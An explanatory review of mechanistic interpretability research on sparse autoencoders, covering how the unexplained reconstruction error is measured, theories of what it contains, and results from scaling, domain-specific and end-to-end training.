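# Whether newer decomposition methods shrink the unexplained residue of language models

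## What a decomposition leaves unexplained and how it is measured

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Much of their recent work is on language models, the networks behind chatbots, and a large share of it relies on decomposition, which means rewriting some part of the model as a sum of simple pieces that a person can examine one at a time. The sum never matches the model exactly. The residue is whatever the pieces fail to reproduce or explain in the model's activations or behaviour. Some researchers expect it to shrink as methods improve. Others suspect that part of what a language model does has no short description, in which case no method could remove the residue without becoming about as complicated as the model.

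### Inside a language model

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. It computes these probabilities using its weights, which are numbers learned in training that stay the same for every text. The numbers it computes from the weights for each particular text are called activations.

The activations form vectors, one for each token of the text. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, trained a small model as a test subject, and its dimensions give a sense of scale: 67 million weights, a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens, vectors of 768 numbers and four layers. Each layer has two steps. Attention moves information between positions in the text, for instance from a name to a later pronoun. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately.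 Neither step overwrites the vector it starts from. Each adds its result to it, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, write the update at layer k as

H′ₖ = Hₖ₋₁ + Attnₖ(Hₖ₋₁), Hₖ = H′ₖ + MLPₖ(H′ₖ)

where H holds the residual-stream vectors of all the tokens. After the last layer the model converts the final vectors into next-token probabilities.

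Neurons, the individual units of an MLP (3,072 per layer in the small model above), are the natural candidates for simple parts, but most are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated kinds of input. The usual explanation is superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a network representing more features than it has dimensions, where a feature is some property of the text such as "written in French". For example, a network can store two features in a single number, one as a positive value and the other as a negative value. If the two rarely occur together, a readout that clips negative values to zero recovers each of them almost perfectly, whereas any linear readout loses at least half of each feature's variance. Superposition therefore loses little information as long as features are sparse, but it spreads each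 feature over many neurons.

Sparsity also suggests a way to undo the scattering. As Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, put the intuition, a whole body of text may span a great many concepts while a single sentence contains very few. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) uses this. It learns a dictionary of directions dᵢ, usually many more than the activation vector x has entries, and rebuilds x from the handful that apply:

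x̂ = b + Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ, with most zᵢ equal to zero

Here b is a constant vector, and each learned unit i is a latent with activation zᵢ and direction dᵢ. In early work on a one-layer model, researchers could label latents with plain phrases such as "Arabic text". The residue at this point in the model is the error vector e = x − x̂.

### Measuring the residue

Any figure for fidelity has to come with a figure for complexity, and the commonest is L0, the average number of parts active per token. L0 alone is not enough. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active latent, simply by having a latent for every point in the space. Such a dictionary would explain nothing. At the other extreme, reconstruction becomes trivial once the number of active latents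 approaches the number of entries in the vector. (Description length, which counts the bits needed for the dictionary and the errors as well, is an attempt to close both loopholes.)

The simplest fidelity measure concerns the activations themselves. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the squared error of the reconstruction with the squared error of always guessing the mean activation x̄, both averaged over many tokens:

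FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖², explained variance = 1 − FVU

An FVU of 0.1 means 90% of variance explained. The trouble is that the average gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most, and in many models one direction dwarfs the rest. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trace this to massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions. If the dominant direction holds a share w₁ of the variance, the total splits into

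FVU(total) = w₁ · FVU(dominant) + (1 − w₁) · FVU(rest)

An SAE reconstructs the dominant direction almost exactly, so the unexplained share of total variance understates the unexplained share outside that direction by a factor of about 1/(1 − w₁), where w₁ is the dominant direction's share of total variance. For Qwen-2.5-7B, that factor was roughly 890. The SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33.0% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

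Even without this problem, a variance figure would be an uncertain guide to behaviour. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues that gave each token in the vocabulary a direction, the change in activation that makes the model more likely to produce that token. The best 16 of these directions captured a median of 6 to 7% of the variance of a vector representing a concept. When the experimenters swapped that small component for the matching component of a second concept, the second concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials. Swapping the large remainder instead had this effect in 5% of trials. The experiment used proprietary models and has no known replication, so the percentages may not carry over to other models. It does show how a decomposition could explain nearly all the variance and still miss the component that most affects the model's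 output.

Researchers therefore also test behaviour directly, by splicing. They put the reconstruction x̂ in place of x, run the remaining layers, and look at the predictions. The standard yardstick is cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln p over a body of text, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. The loss increase is

ΔL = L(spliced) − L(original)

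KL divergence compares the spliced model with the original model instead of with the text. If p and q are the two models' next-token distributions,

KL(p‖q) = Σᵥ p(v) · ln[p(v)/q(v)]

summed over every token v in the vocabulary and averaged over positions. It is zero only when the distributions are identical, and so it picks up changes that the loss misses. Say the original model gives "mat" 0.6, "rug" 0.3 and "moon" 0.1, the spliced model gives 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and the next word is "mat". The loss at that position is the same for both, while the KL divergence is 0.22. The two measures would agree on average only if the original model's probabilities were exactly the true frequencies of the text.

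A loss increase of 0.2 is hard to judge in isolation. For this reason many papers report loss recovered, which sets the increase against the damage from deleting the activation altogether:

Loss recovered = [L(zeroed) − L(spliced)] / [L(zeroed) − L(original)]

Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0. Its loss rises to 8.0 when the activations at one layer are set to zero, but only to 3.2 when they are replaced with an SAE's reconstruction. Loss recovered is (8.0 − 3.2)/(8.0 − 3.0), or 96%, so the SAE appears to explain the layer almost completely.

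The alternative is to express the lost performance in terms of training compute. Pretraining compute recovered is the share of the original training compute that the model had used when its loss equaled the spliced model's loss. Loss falls very slowly late in training, so a small gap can correspond to a lot of compute. Suppose the invented model's training curve was L(c) = 2 + c^(−0.1), where c is the share of compute used. That curve ends at 3.0, and it passed through 3.2 when c was 1.2^(−10), about 0.16. Splicing in the SAE that recovers 96% of the loss gives a loss of 3.2, which the original model reached after about 16% of its training compute.

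| Spliced loss | Loss increase | Loss recovered | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.05 | 0.05 | 99% | 61% |
| 3.20 | 0.20 | 96% | 16% |
| 4.00 | 1.00 | 80% | 0.1% |

The curve is made up, but real ones behave similarly. The small model that Bushnaq and colleagues trained had a loss of 2.71. One version of their decomposition had a loss of 2.94, which is 0.23 higher, and recovered 11.8% of the training compute. Another version had a loss of 2.72 and still recovered only 82.4%.

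Loss recovered can make a reconstruction look better than it is because the baseline is so poor. Setting the residual stream to zero at some layer deletes everything the earlier layers computed, and the model can then barely predict text. In the example, a loss of 8.0 means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about one in 3,000. Any reconstruction that avoids this collapse gets most of the possible score, including the one in the table's last row, which matches a model that has hardly begun to train. Gao and colleagues made this objection when they proposed the compute measure, and their largest SAE, trained on GPT-4, scored 98.2% on loss recovered and 10% on compute. Some researchers replace the activation with its average value instead of zero. If that lowered the invented model's baseline loss from 8.0 to 5.0, the same SAE would score 90%. Shi and colleagues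 warn that scores with different baselines are not comparable.

The compute measure also has weaknesses. It depends on the shape of one model's training curve, and Bushnaq and colleagues caution that comparing two models assumes both used their training compute about equally efficiently. A spliced model may also fail in different places than a partly trained model with the same loss. Still, the compute measure estimates how much of what the model learned is missing from the explanation, which loss recovered does not.

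### Three readings of the residue

None of these measures shows what the residue is made of. One possible explanation is poor fit, meaning that the dictionary is too small or was not trained as well as it could have been. Such faults do exist. Some latents never activate after training, and some training penalties shrink every reconstruction slightly. Delisle and Tan corrected another fault by removing the dominant direction from the activations before training the SAE and adding it back to the output afterwards. With the same number of active latents, this reduced the error outside that direction by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by only 0.8 to 4.9% in the other models they tested. If poor fit explained all of the residue, larger dictionaries and better training would bring it towards zero without any change in the kind of part used.

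The parts may also have the wrong form. A model may represent the days of the week as points around a circle, and a dictionary of straight directions has to approximate the circle with several latents. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for signs of such a mismatch in the error vectors of SAEs. They fitted the best linear map from the activation to the error, called the part it predicted "linear error", and called the remainder "nonlinear error". In the middle layers they studied most closely, with the number of active latents held fixed, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant while the dictionaries grew by orders of magnitude (in other layers it fell somewhat). Leaving out the nonlinear error raised the model's loss about in proportion to the error's size. They concluded that SAEs could be made "better, not just bigger".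 The split depends on one linear fit, and the remainder may contain more than nonlinear structure, but scaling reduced it the least.

Bushnaq and colleagues take the complaint about form further. They argue that the parts should be pieces of the model's weights, because the model computes with weights and nonlinearities, while SAEs and related methods approximate it with functions of a different kind. If form is the problem, the residue should level off within each family of methods, then drop when researchers switch to parts with a more suitable form, without an increase in the number of parts in use.

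The most pessimistic reading is that some of the computation has no short description in any form. Gao and colleagues found that a curve fitted to their SAEs' falling error matched much better with a constant added, which suggests that some error would remain at any dictionary size. They speculated that activations might contain unstructured noise. As Shi and colleagues note, a constant extrapolated from one family of methods does not prove a floor for all methods. If the pessimistic reading is right, the residue will fall only as fast as researchers add complexity, and a new kind of part will change what is left unexplained without reducing the amount at a given level of complexity.

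A plateau among SAEs is therefore weak evidence that no short description of the model exists, because SAEs would also plateau if they used the wrong kind of part. Comparing methods that use different kinds of part at equal complexity would distinguish the two explanations. There is no general procedure for finding the shortest description of an object, so repeated failures cannot establish that no short description exists, but a single success would show that one does.

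Hendrycks and Hiscott make the case for doubt in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They compare language models to complex systems such as the weather and living organisms, where countless weak interactions produce the behaviour and scientists do better to study large-scale patterns. Their central argument is that an advanced model's weights fill terabytes, and they think it unlikely that its behaviour could be compressed into an explanation of a paragraph or so. If it could, the model itself could probably have been far smaller. They add that compression discards the many rare cases that no simple rule covers, and that the risks often lie in those cases.

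Few decompositions aim for a description as short as a paragraph, so the criticism of such descriptions applies to few of them. Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition has about 10,000 parts in use across all text but about 205 at any one position, so the whole description is long and each application of it is much shorter. The critics' point about rare cases is harder to answer. Shi and colleagues report that, in tests on synthetic data where the true features were known, SAEs recovered mainly the frequent ones. A residue that is small on average could be concentrated in the situations that the critics worry about.

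On the reductionist side, Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend the Explanatory View Hypothesis that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay in April 2025 that, according to AI Frontiers, predicted an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Bushnaq and colleagues are more cautious reductionists. Their method looks for a network's true mechanisms, but they concede in a footnote that one must first accept that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

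In March 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind announced that they were giving SAEs lower priority after SAEs did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. Peng and colleagues reply that such failures concern tasks in which the researcher already knows which concept to look for, and that SAEs remain valuable for finding concepts nobody had thought to name. Their argument would hold even if a large residue turned out to be permanent, because an incomplete list of concepts can still include unexpected ones.

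### Same output, different computation

All the measures above would give a perfect score to a stand-in that reproduced the model's activations or predictions through a different computation. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, calls this the problem of mechanistic faithfulness and compares it to sorting. Many algorithms can sort a list, and the sorted list alone is not enough to tell which one ran. Two such programs stopped halfway would have different partial lists, and an error introduced at that point would spread differently through each.

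Good reconstruction is thus necessary for a faithful decomposition but, as Bushnaq and colleagues say, not sufficient. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives a toy example, a small logical network whose true workings were known in advance. The replacement matched the network's behaviour but turned a computation of several successive steps into a sum of single-step ones.

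Nobody has a true account of how a real language model works to compare a decomposition against, so researchers use indirect tests, such as checking whether the decomposition's explanation changes when the meaning of the text does not. Ladner and Althoff replaced one word in a sentence with a synonym and compared the 20 most active latents before and after. The overlap between the two sets at the worst layer was 0.27 for an SAE on GPT-2, where 1 would mean no change, and 0.70 for a transcoder, which imitates the MLP instead of reconstructing the residual stream. Part of that instability comes from GPT-2 itself, whose next-token prediction changed for 21% of the substitutions.

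## Standard sparse autoencoders and their reconstruction error

A standard SAE decomposes the activations at one site in the model, most often the residual stream after a chosen layer. An encoder turns the activation vector x into a list of latent activations z, and a decoder turns z back into an approximation x̂. Gao and colleagues write the basic version as

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

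The vector x has d entries and z has n, with n usually much larger than d. The encoder first subtracts a learned constant vector, b_pre, from x, then multiplies the difference by the matrix W_enc. Each row of W_enc corresponds to one latent and produces a large number when the difference points in that row's direction. The encoder then adds a learned offset, b_enc, and applies ReLU, which sets negative results to zero. The columns of W_dec are the dictionary directions dᵢ, so the second equation is the weighted sum given earlier, with b_pre as its constant.

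Training adjusts the matrices and constants to minimise

Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, called an L1 penalty, pushes most latents to zero, and λ sets how much extra error to accept in exchange for sparsity. The penalty also causes the shrinkage mentioned earlier, because it grows with the size of each activation as well as with the number of active latents. Suppose x is a times one dictionary direction of length 1. The loss is then (a − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = a − λ/2, so the reconstruction is too small even though the SAE has found the right direction.

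Gao and colleagues avoided it with a rule called TopK. The encoder computes W_enc(x − b_pre), keeps the k largest results and sets the others to zero. With k = 2, the values 4.1, 0.3, 2.2 and 1.9 become 4.1, 0, 2.2 and 0. The rule fixes the number of active latents (L0) at k, so the loss needs only the squared error and, as *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out, SAEs are easier to compare. The drawback is that simple tokens get as many latents as complicated ones, which Gao and colleagues concede is probably not optimal. Another common variant, JumpReLU, learns a threshold for each latent, keeps values above it unchanged and sets the rest to zero.

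Gao and colleagues found that, without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents in large dictionaries stopped activating during training. They initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a second loss that trained inactive latents to reconstruct the remaining error. These changes reduced the share of dead latents to 7% in their largest SAE.

Nothing in the loss refers to the model's predictions. Squared error treats all mistakes of the same length as equally bad, whichever direction they point in (a later family of SAEs trains on the change in the model's output instead). Low error also leaves the choice of parts open. A proof in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* covers activations that all lie along one line, x = av, where v has length 1. Take any u of length 1 perpendicular to v and build two latents with directions

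d₊ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u, d₋ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u

For positive a, giving both latents the activation a/(2 cos θ) makes their u parts cancel and reproduces av exactly. This works for every angle θ between 0 and 90 degrees, so infinitely many SAEs have zero error. As θ approaches 90 degrees, both latents become nearly perpendicular to v, and the error from deleting one of them grows without limit.

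A milder version of the problem occurs in real training, where an SAE can reach its final reconstruction error long before its directions settle. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, the error of SAEs trained on a small algorithmic model stopped improving after about 20 passes through the data, while the agreement between dictionaries trained from different random starting points kept rising for more than 1,000 passes.

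### Scaling up to GPT-4

Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4, at a layer five-sixths of the way through the network. The largest had 16 million latents and trained on 40 billion tokens. They summarised the results in a formula for the unexplained fraction of variance, given n latents of which k are active:

FVU(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k · ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

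The first term falls as the dictionary size n grows, but the second, the "irreducible" part, does not depend on n.

| Active latents (k) | Total latents (n) | Predicted FVU | Part that does not depend on n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 131,000 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| 32 | 16.8 million | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 128 | 131,000 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| 128 | 16.8 million | 0.23 | 0.18 |

With 128 active latents (k = 128) and 16.8 million in total, the second term accounts for about three-quarters of the predicted error. Halving the rest takes about 23 times as many total latents at k = 128 and about 71 times as many at k = 32.

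"Irreducible" here means only that a larger dictionary does not reduce the second term. The term does fall by about 11% for each fourfold increase in k, the number of active latents, although the formula holds only while k is small compared with the length of the activation vector. A control experiment reported by Shi and colleagues gives some support to the suggestion that the term comes from unstructured noise. Error on pure Gaussian noise fell with dictionary size to the power −0.04, compared with −0.26 on activations from GPT-2 small. Noise would therefore produce a nearly constant error, but so might structure that the dictionary represents poorly.

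The best-known result is from the splicing test mentioned earlier, in which the 16-million-latent SAE raised GPT-4's loss to that of a model trained with about 10% of its pretraining compute. The test replaced the residual stream at one layer and used texts only 64 tokens long. Gao and colleagues reported this figure in 2024 and expected better optimisation to improve it. But they also found that, with the number of active latents fixed, larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionaries grew.

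Splicing also assumes that researchers understand every latent perfectly. Gao and colleagues tested GPT-2 small SAEs without that assumption. They described each latent with short token patterns containing wildcards, predicted its activation from those patterns alone, and spliced in the predictions. The patterns explained more of the model than word-pair statistics did, and larger, sparser SAEs did better. The pattern language was very simple, so this test understates what a person could explain, but it includes the error from imperfect explanations of latents, which the usual splicing test leaves out.

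### Feature splitting

A larger dictionary can lower the error by adding features that the smaller one missed or by dividing a feature that the smaller one already had. The latter is called feature splitting. For example, a single latent for apostrophes might be replaced by several latents for apostrophes in different contexts. These finer latents may match distinctions that the model makes, or they may exist only because they suit the SAE's training objective.

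Shi and colleagues describe a case of the latter kind that Makelov and colleagues built. The data came from two overlapping clouds of points in 100 dimensions, so there were exactly two true features. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents still scored better on error and sparsity combined than the best dictionary of two. In GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues also found a simple binary property of a prompt spread over at least ten latents, most of which responded to small, separate and seemingly arbitrary sets of prompts.

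A related fault, absorption, can occur without changing the reconstruction error. In one SAE on Gemma 2 2B, a latent for words beginning with S did not activate on "short" because a latent for that particular word encoded the first letter instead. Training favours this because one active latent incurs a smaller penalty than two.

Larger SAEs reconstruct better partly because they capture information that smaller ones miss, and not only because they split existing latents. Leask and colleagues took latents from a large SAE that resembled nothing in a smaller one and added them to the smaller one, which lowered its squared error by about 10%. But when they trained a second SAE on the dictionary directions of a 49,152-latent SAE, it explained 55% of the variance among those directions using about four latents for each. Many latents that look like basic units may therefore be combinations of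 more general ones.

### Whether the errors do unusual damage

If an SAE dropped only noise, its errors should be fairly harmless to the model's predictions. In March 2024 Wes Gurnee tested this on GPT-2 small by replacing each token's activation with its SAE reconstruction and, separately, with a random point at the same distance from the activation. Over 2 million tokens, the reconstructions from residual stream SAEs caused a KL divergence from the original predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as high as the random points did, depending on the layer. For SAEs trained on attention output, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. Shrinkage was not the cause, because rescaling the original activation to the reconstruction's length changed the predictions very little.

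The finding suggested that SAEs were systematically losing what the model relies on most, but the comparison with a random vector was weak. Activations vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others, while a random vector spreads its length over all of them. Much of that length may go into directions that have little effect on the model's output.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the test with more realistic errors as baselines. They took the direction of the error from the difference between two random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations, or between two real activations. (Earlier work had moved the original activation towards another one, which is damaging in itself because it partly erases the original.) They again found a gap between SAE errors and ordinary random errors, but most of it disappeared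 with the new baselines. At layer 6, the KL divergence was nearly the same for SAE errors as for random ones with matching covariance. Results varied considerably between layers, so Engels and colleagues slightly overstate the finding when they write that the effect disappears.

The SAE's errors are thus about as harmful as natural variation of the same size. This resolves the puzzle, but the errors are still not benign, because the model uses natural variation in its computation.

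In GPT-2, real activations sit on plateaus, where small changes barely affect the model's output. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that artificial activations assembled from SAE latents lacked these plateaus, even when their statistics and geometry resembled those of real activations. The paper concludes that real activations are more than "bags of SAE latents".

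### Linear and nonlinear error

Engels and colleagues split the error vector e into a linear part, which a linear map Bx + c predicts from x, and a nonlinear remainder. They fitted the map on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000. They used published SAEs for Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion weights) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion).

A linear map can predict part of the error if the SAE has missed some features. Suppose the dictionary lacks a feature whose direction is perpendicular to everything else. The error then contains that feature's whole contribution to x, and a linear projection of x onto the missing direction recovers it.

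According to the abstract, a linear map predicts about half of the error vector and over 90% of its norm (its length). These figures are R² values, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average. Across SAEs, they ranged from 0.15 to 0.72 for the vector and from 0.70 to 0.95 for the squared norm.

The 90% figure for the norm shows that the size of the error on a given token can be predicted from the activation. It does not mean that 90% of the error is linear, because a vector's length does not determine its direction.

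Shi and colleagues caution that the R² for the error vector is an average that weights every coordinate equally, regardless of how much the error varies in each. If an error has two coordinates, one with variance 9 and an R² of 0.2 and the other with variance 1 and an R² of 0.8, the average R² is 0.5, but the prediction explains only (1.8 + 0.8)/10, or 26%, of the total variance. "About half of the error vector" may therefore overstate or understate the share of its variance that can be predicted linearly. A successful prediction also doesn't identify any interpretable features in the error.

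Adding the linear error back to the reconstruction before splicing recovered lost performance roughly in proportion to the size of that error, or perhaps slightly more. The nonlinear error's effect was also proportional to its size, so it too harms performance. It is less certain that the two errors differ in kind. New SAEs trained on each part left 59% of the variance unexplained for the nonlinear error and 54% for the linear error, and the latents from the nonlinear error were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. These differences are in the expected direction but modest.

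A standard encoder chooses latents in a single pass and may choose badly. Gradient pursuit keeps the dictionary fixed and searches for a good combination of latents for each activation, adding them one at a time and adjusting their strengths. With the same number of active latents, it reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but barely changed the nonlinear part, which larger dictionaries had also done little to reduce. A poor choice of latents therefore explains little of the error, and most of it must come from the dictionary, the limit on active latents or the activations themselves. Reconstructions from the preceding attention step, MLP and layer helped a little more, predicting between 4 and 14% of the nonlinear error.

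Engels and colleagues propose that the error has three sources:

e = features not yet learned + dense component + introduced error

The dense component is anything in the activation that no small set of directions can represent, such as noise. Introduced error comes from the SAE itself, which imperfectly reproduces even the features it has learned. They suggest that the linear error consists mostly of the first two, and the nonlinear error mostly of introduced error. If so, the nonlinear error that persists as dictionaries grow comes largely from the SAE, and is poor evidence that the model contains something indescribable.

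To check this, they used an SAE's own reconstructions as stand-in activations, hid some of its latents, and added known amounts of noise. Their estimates of the dense component and of the introduced error correlated at 0.98 and 0.90 with the noise they had added. But the method failed on sums of random vectors, so it depends on real activations having roughly the structure of SAE reconstructions. It also assumes that no linear map can predict introduced error. Where one can, the method counts some of the SAE's own error as dense structure in the model.

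The stronger hint of a floor is in the total error. For layer 20 of the larger Gemma model, with about 60 active latents, Shi and colleagues give the fitted curve as

FVU(n) = 0.186 + 2.708 · n^(−0.317)

This is 0.31 for 16,000 latents and 0.22 for a million, and the curve levels off above the estimated nonlinear error. Some linearly predictable error would then remain however large the dictionary became, as expected if there is a dense component. But this floor is an extrapolation and applies to only one level of sparsity. Allowing more active latents reduced the nonlinear error as well. The experiments show that adding latents has sharply diminishing returns when the number active per token stays fixed, but not that the error is irreducible.

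### Narrower training data

The features an SAE has not yet learned ought to be the easiest part of the error to remove, though there may be a great many of them. Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the largest SAE trained on it, with 34 million latents, had features for only about 60% of them. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) of the company Parsed tried to reduce the number of features an SAE has to learn instead of enlarging the dictionary. They trained JumpReLU SAEs only on medical text (about 195,000 examples, or 50 million tokens), using layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models, and compared them with Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs trained on general text.

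At every sparsity level tested, the medical SAEs explained about 15 to 20% more variance than the general SAEs and scored higher on loss recovered. Their latents responded to topics such as infectious mononucleosis or the loss of taste, while some of the Gemma Scope latents active on the same kind of text responded to words such as "often" or "overall". A linear map predicted less of the medical SAEs' remaining error, which is consistent with their having learned features that the general SAEs lacked.

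The effect on nonlinear error is less clear. O'Neill and colleagues describe this error as smaller but report a higher nonlinear FVU. Their formula defines nonlinear FVU as a share of the activation's total variance, so a higher value means more nonlinear error in absolute terms. The safest conclusion is that narrowing the data removed linear error, which larger dictionaries also reduce, but did not solve the problem of nonlinear error.

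About 94% of the examples came from a single collection of entrance-exam questions, and O'Neill and colleagues put all the sources into a uniform format. Some of the gain may reflect how regular that text is, and clinical notes or research papers could be harder to reconstruct. An SAE trained this way also does not explain what the model does outside medicine. Covering the whole model would require a dictionary for every domain and a rule for texts that mix domains, and all of those latents would add to the length of the explanation. Results from only one domain do not show whether a set of specialised dictionaries would leave less unexplained than a general dictionary of the same total size.

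## Dictionaries trained on the model's output

A standard SAE learns to reproduce whatever varies most in the activations, whether or not later layers use it. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) argue that such an SAE may waste much of its limited capacity on features that matter little to the model's performance. They instead trained SAEs to preserve the model's predictions. Replacing activations with an SAE's output increases the model's loss. If changing only the training objective makes that increase much smaller, the part that disappears was caused by the old objective and not by a limit on what a sparse dictionary can describe.

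### What squared error rewards

The effect of a reconstruction error e = x − x̂ on the predictions depends on its direction as well as its length. For small errors,

KL ≈ ½ eᵀGe, where G = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

Here p lists the original next-token probabilities, and diag(p) is the matrix with those probabilities on its diagonal. J records how each logit (the raw score the model converts into a token's probability) responds to a small change in each entry of the activation. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) treats G as the natural way to measure distance between activations, because two activations that are close in the ordinary sense can lead to very different predictions, but its experiments do not compute G. Squared error is eᵀe, so it ranks errors by the damage they do only if G is the same in every direction.

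Suppose an activation has two independent components with variances of 100 and 1, and that G is 0.0002 along the first and 0.5 along the second. A dictionary with room for one component minimises squared error by keeping the first. This leaves an average squared error of 1 and a KL divergence of about 0.25. Keeping the second would leave a squared error of 100 but a KL divergence of 0.01.

Braun and colleagues found a direction of this kind at layer 10 of GPT-2 small. The activations vary more along it than along any other direction, and the first token of each text has an extreme value there. At later positions, the value hardly affects the model's predictions. When the researchers replaced it at those positions with values from other texts, the KL divergence from the original predictions was only 0.01, the lowest among the 30 directions with the most variance. An SAE trained on squared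 error still reproduced this component faithfully.

Training a dictionary on KL divergence directly limits how much it changes the model's output probabilities. *FACE* (2025), a paper on image classifiers, argues this from Pinsker's inequality. If the KL divergence between two distributions is at most ε, the probabilities they give to any set of outcomes differ by at most √(ε/2). A KL divergence of 0.02 therefore allows a difference of at most 10 percentage points. A small squared error does not by itself limit this difference.

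### Three loss functions

Braun and colleagues compared three ways to train an SAE with a ReLU encoder and an L1 penalty. Let xₗ be the activation at the layer l where the SAE sits, x̂ₗ its reconstruction and zᵢ the latent activations. Let y be the original model's next-token distribution and ŷ the spliced model's. The losses are

Local: ‖xₗ − x̂ₗ‖² + φ Σᵢ zᵢ

End-to-end: KL(ŷ, y) + φ Σᵢ zᵢ

End-to-end with downstream reconstruction: KL(ŷ, y) + φ Σᵢ zᵢ + [β/(L − l)] Σₖ ‖x̂ₖ − xₖ‖²

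The local loss is the standard one, and φ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty in all three losses. In the last loss, L is the number of layers and k runs from l + 1 to L − 1. For these later layers, x̂ₖ is the activation that the model computes at layer k after the splice, not the output of another SAE. β sets how strongly the loss penalizes the difference between x̂ₖ and the original activation.

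An end-to-end training step runs the model twice on the same text. The first run gives y, and the second, with the SAE's reconstruction replacing the activations at layer l, gives ŷ. Training backpropagates the difference between ŷ and y through the later layers to update the SAE, while the model's weights stay fixed. Neither end-to-end loss contains a term for error at layer l, so the SAE can discard anything at that layer that has no effect later in the model.

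### Results on GPT-2 small

Each SAE started with 46,080 latents and trained on 400,000 passages of 1,024 tokens. The table compares SAEs with roughly equal loss increases. A latent counts as in use if it activated at least once in 500,000 tokens.

| Layer | Loss function | Active latents per token (L0) | Latents in use | Loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Local | 73.5 | 41,000 | 0.016 |
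| 2 | End-to-end | 33.4 | 22,000 | 0.020 |
| 2 | With downstream reconstruction | 36.2 | 18,000 | 0.015 |
| 6 | Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.144 |
| 6 | End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.145 |
| 6 | With downstream reconstruction | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.124 |
| 10 | Local | 162.7 | 33,000 | 0.122 |
| 10 | End-to-end | 62.3 | 25,000 | 0.131 |
| 10 | With downstream reconstruction | 70.2 | 25,000 | 0.144 |

The plain end-to-end SAEs needed 38 to 45% as many active latents as the local ones, and those with downstream reconstruction needed 43 to 53% as many. The SAEs being compared had only roughly equal loss increases. At layer 6, for instance, the downstream SAE also had a lower loss increase than the local one, so the L0 figures understate its advantage there.

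The gain is just as clear when the SAEs have about the same number of active latents. With around 40 active latents at layer 6, a local SAE increased the loss by 0.228 and an end-to-end one by 0.099. With 50 to 300 active latents, the loss increase for both end-to-end versions was less than 45% of that for local SAEs.

Training dictionaries on the model's output took 2 to 3.5 times as long as training local SAEs. At layer 6 it took 11 hours and 20 minutes on one GPU, compared with 4 hours and 45 minutes. But the extra compute does not explain the improvement, since local SAEs barely improved with a dictionary two-thirds larger or with twice as many passages.

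All three kinds of SAE use the same kind of part, and the end-to-end ones increase the loss less without having more parts active. More than half of the local SAEs' loss increase at this layer was therefore avoidable, which is evidence against treating that increase as a measure of what has no short description. However, Braun and colleagues tested only two small models, GPT-2 small and a one-million-weight model trained on simple stories, and they replaced activations at one layer at a time.

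The test of whether the latents were still understandable used two language models. One wrote an explanation of each latent from five strongly activating examples, and the other used that explanation to predict the latent's activations on other text. For SAEs with similar L0, the scores of the local and downstream versions did not differ significantly. For SAEs with similar loss increases, the downstream version scored higher by 0.08 at layer 2 and 0.10 at layer 6, with no significant difference at layer 10. The local SAEs in the second comparison had about twice as many active latents, which may be why they scored lower. The published scores do not include the plain end-to-end version.

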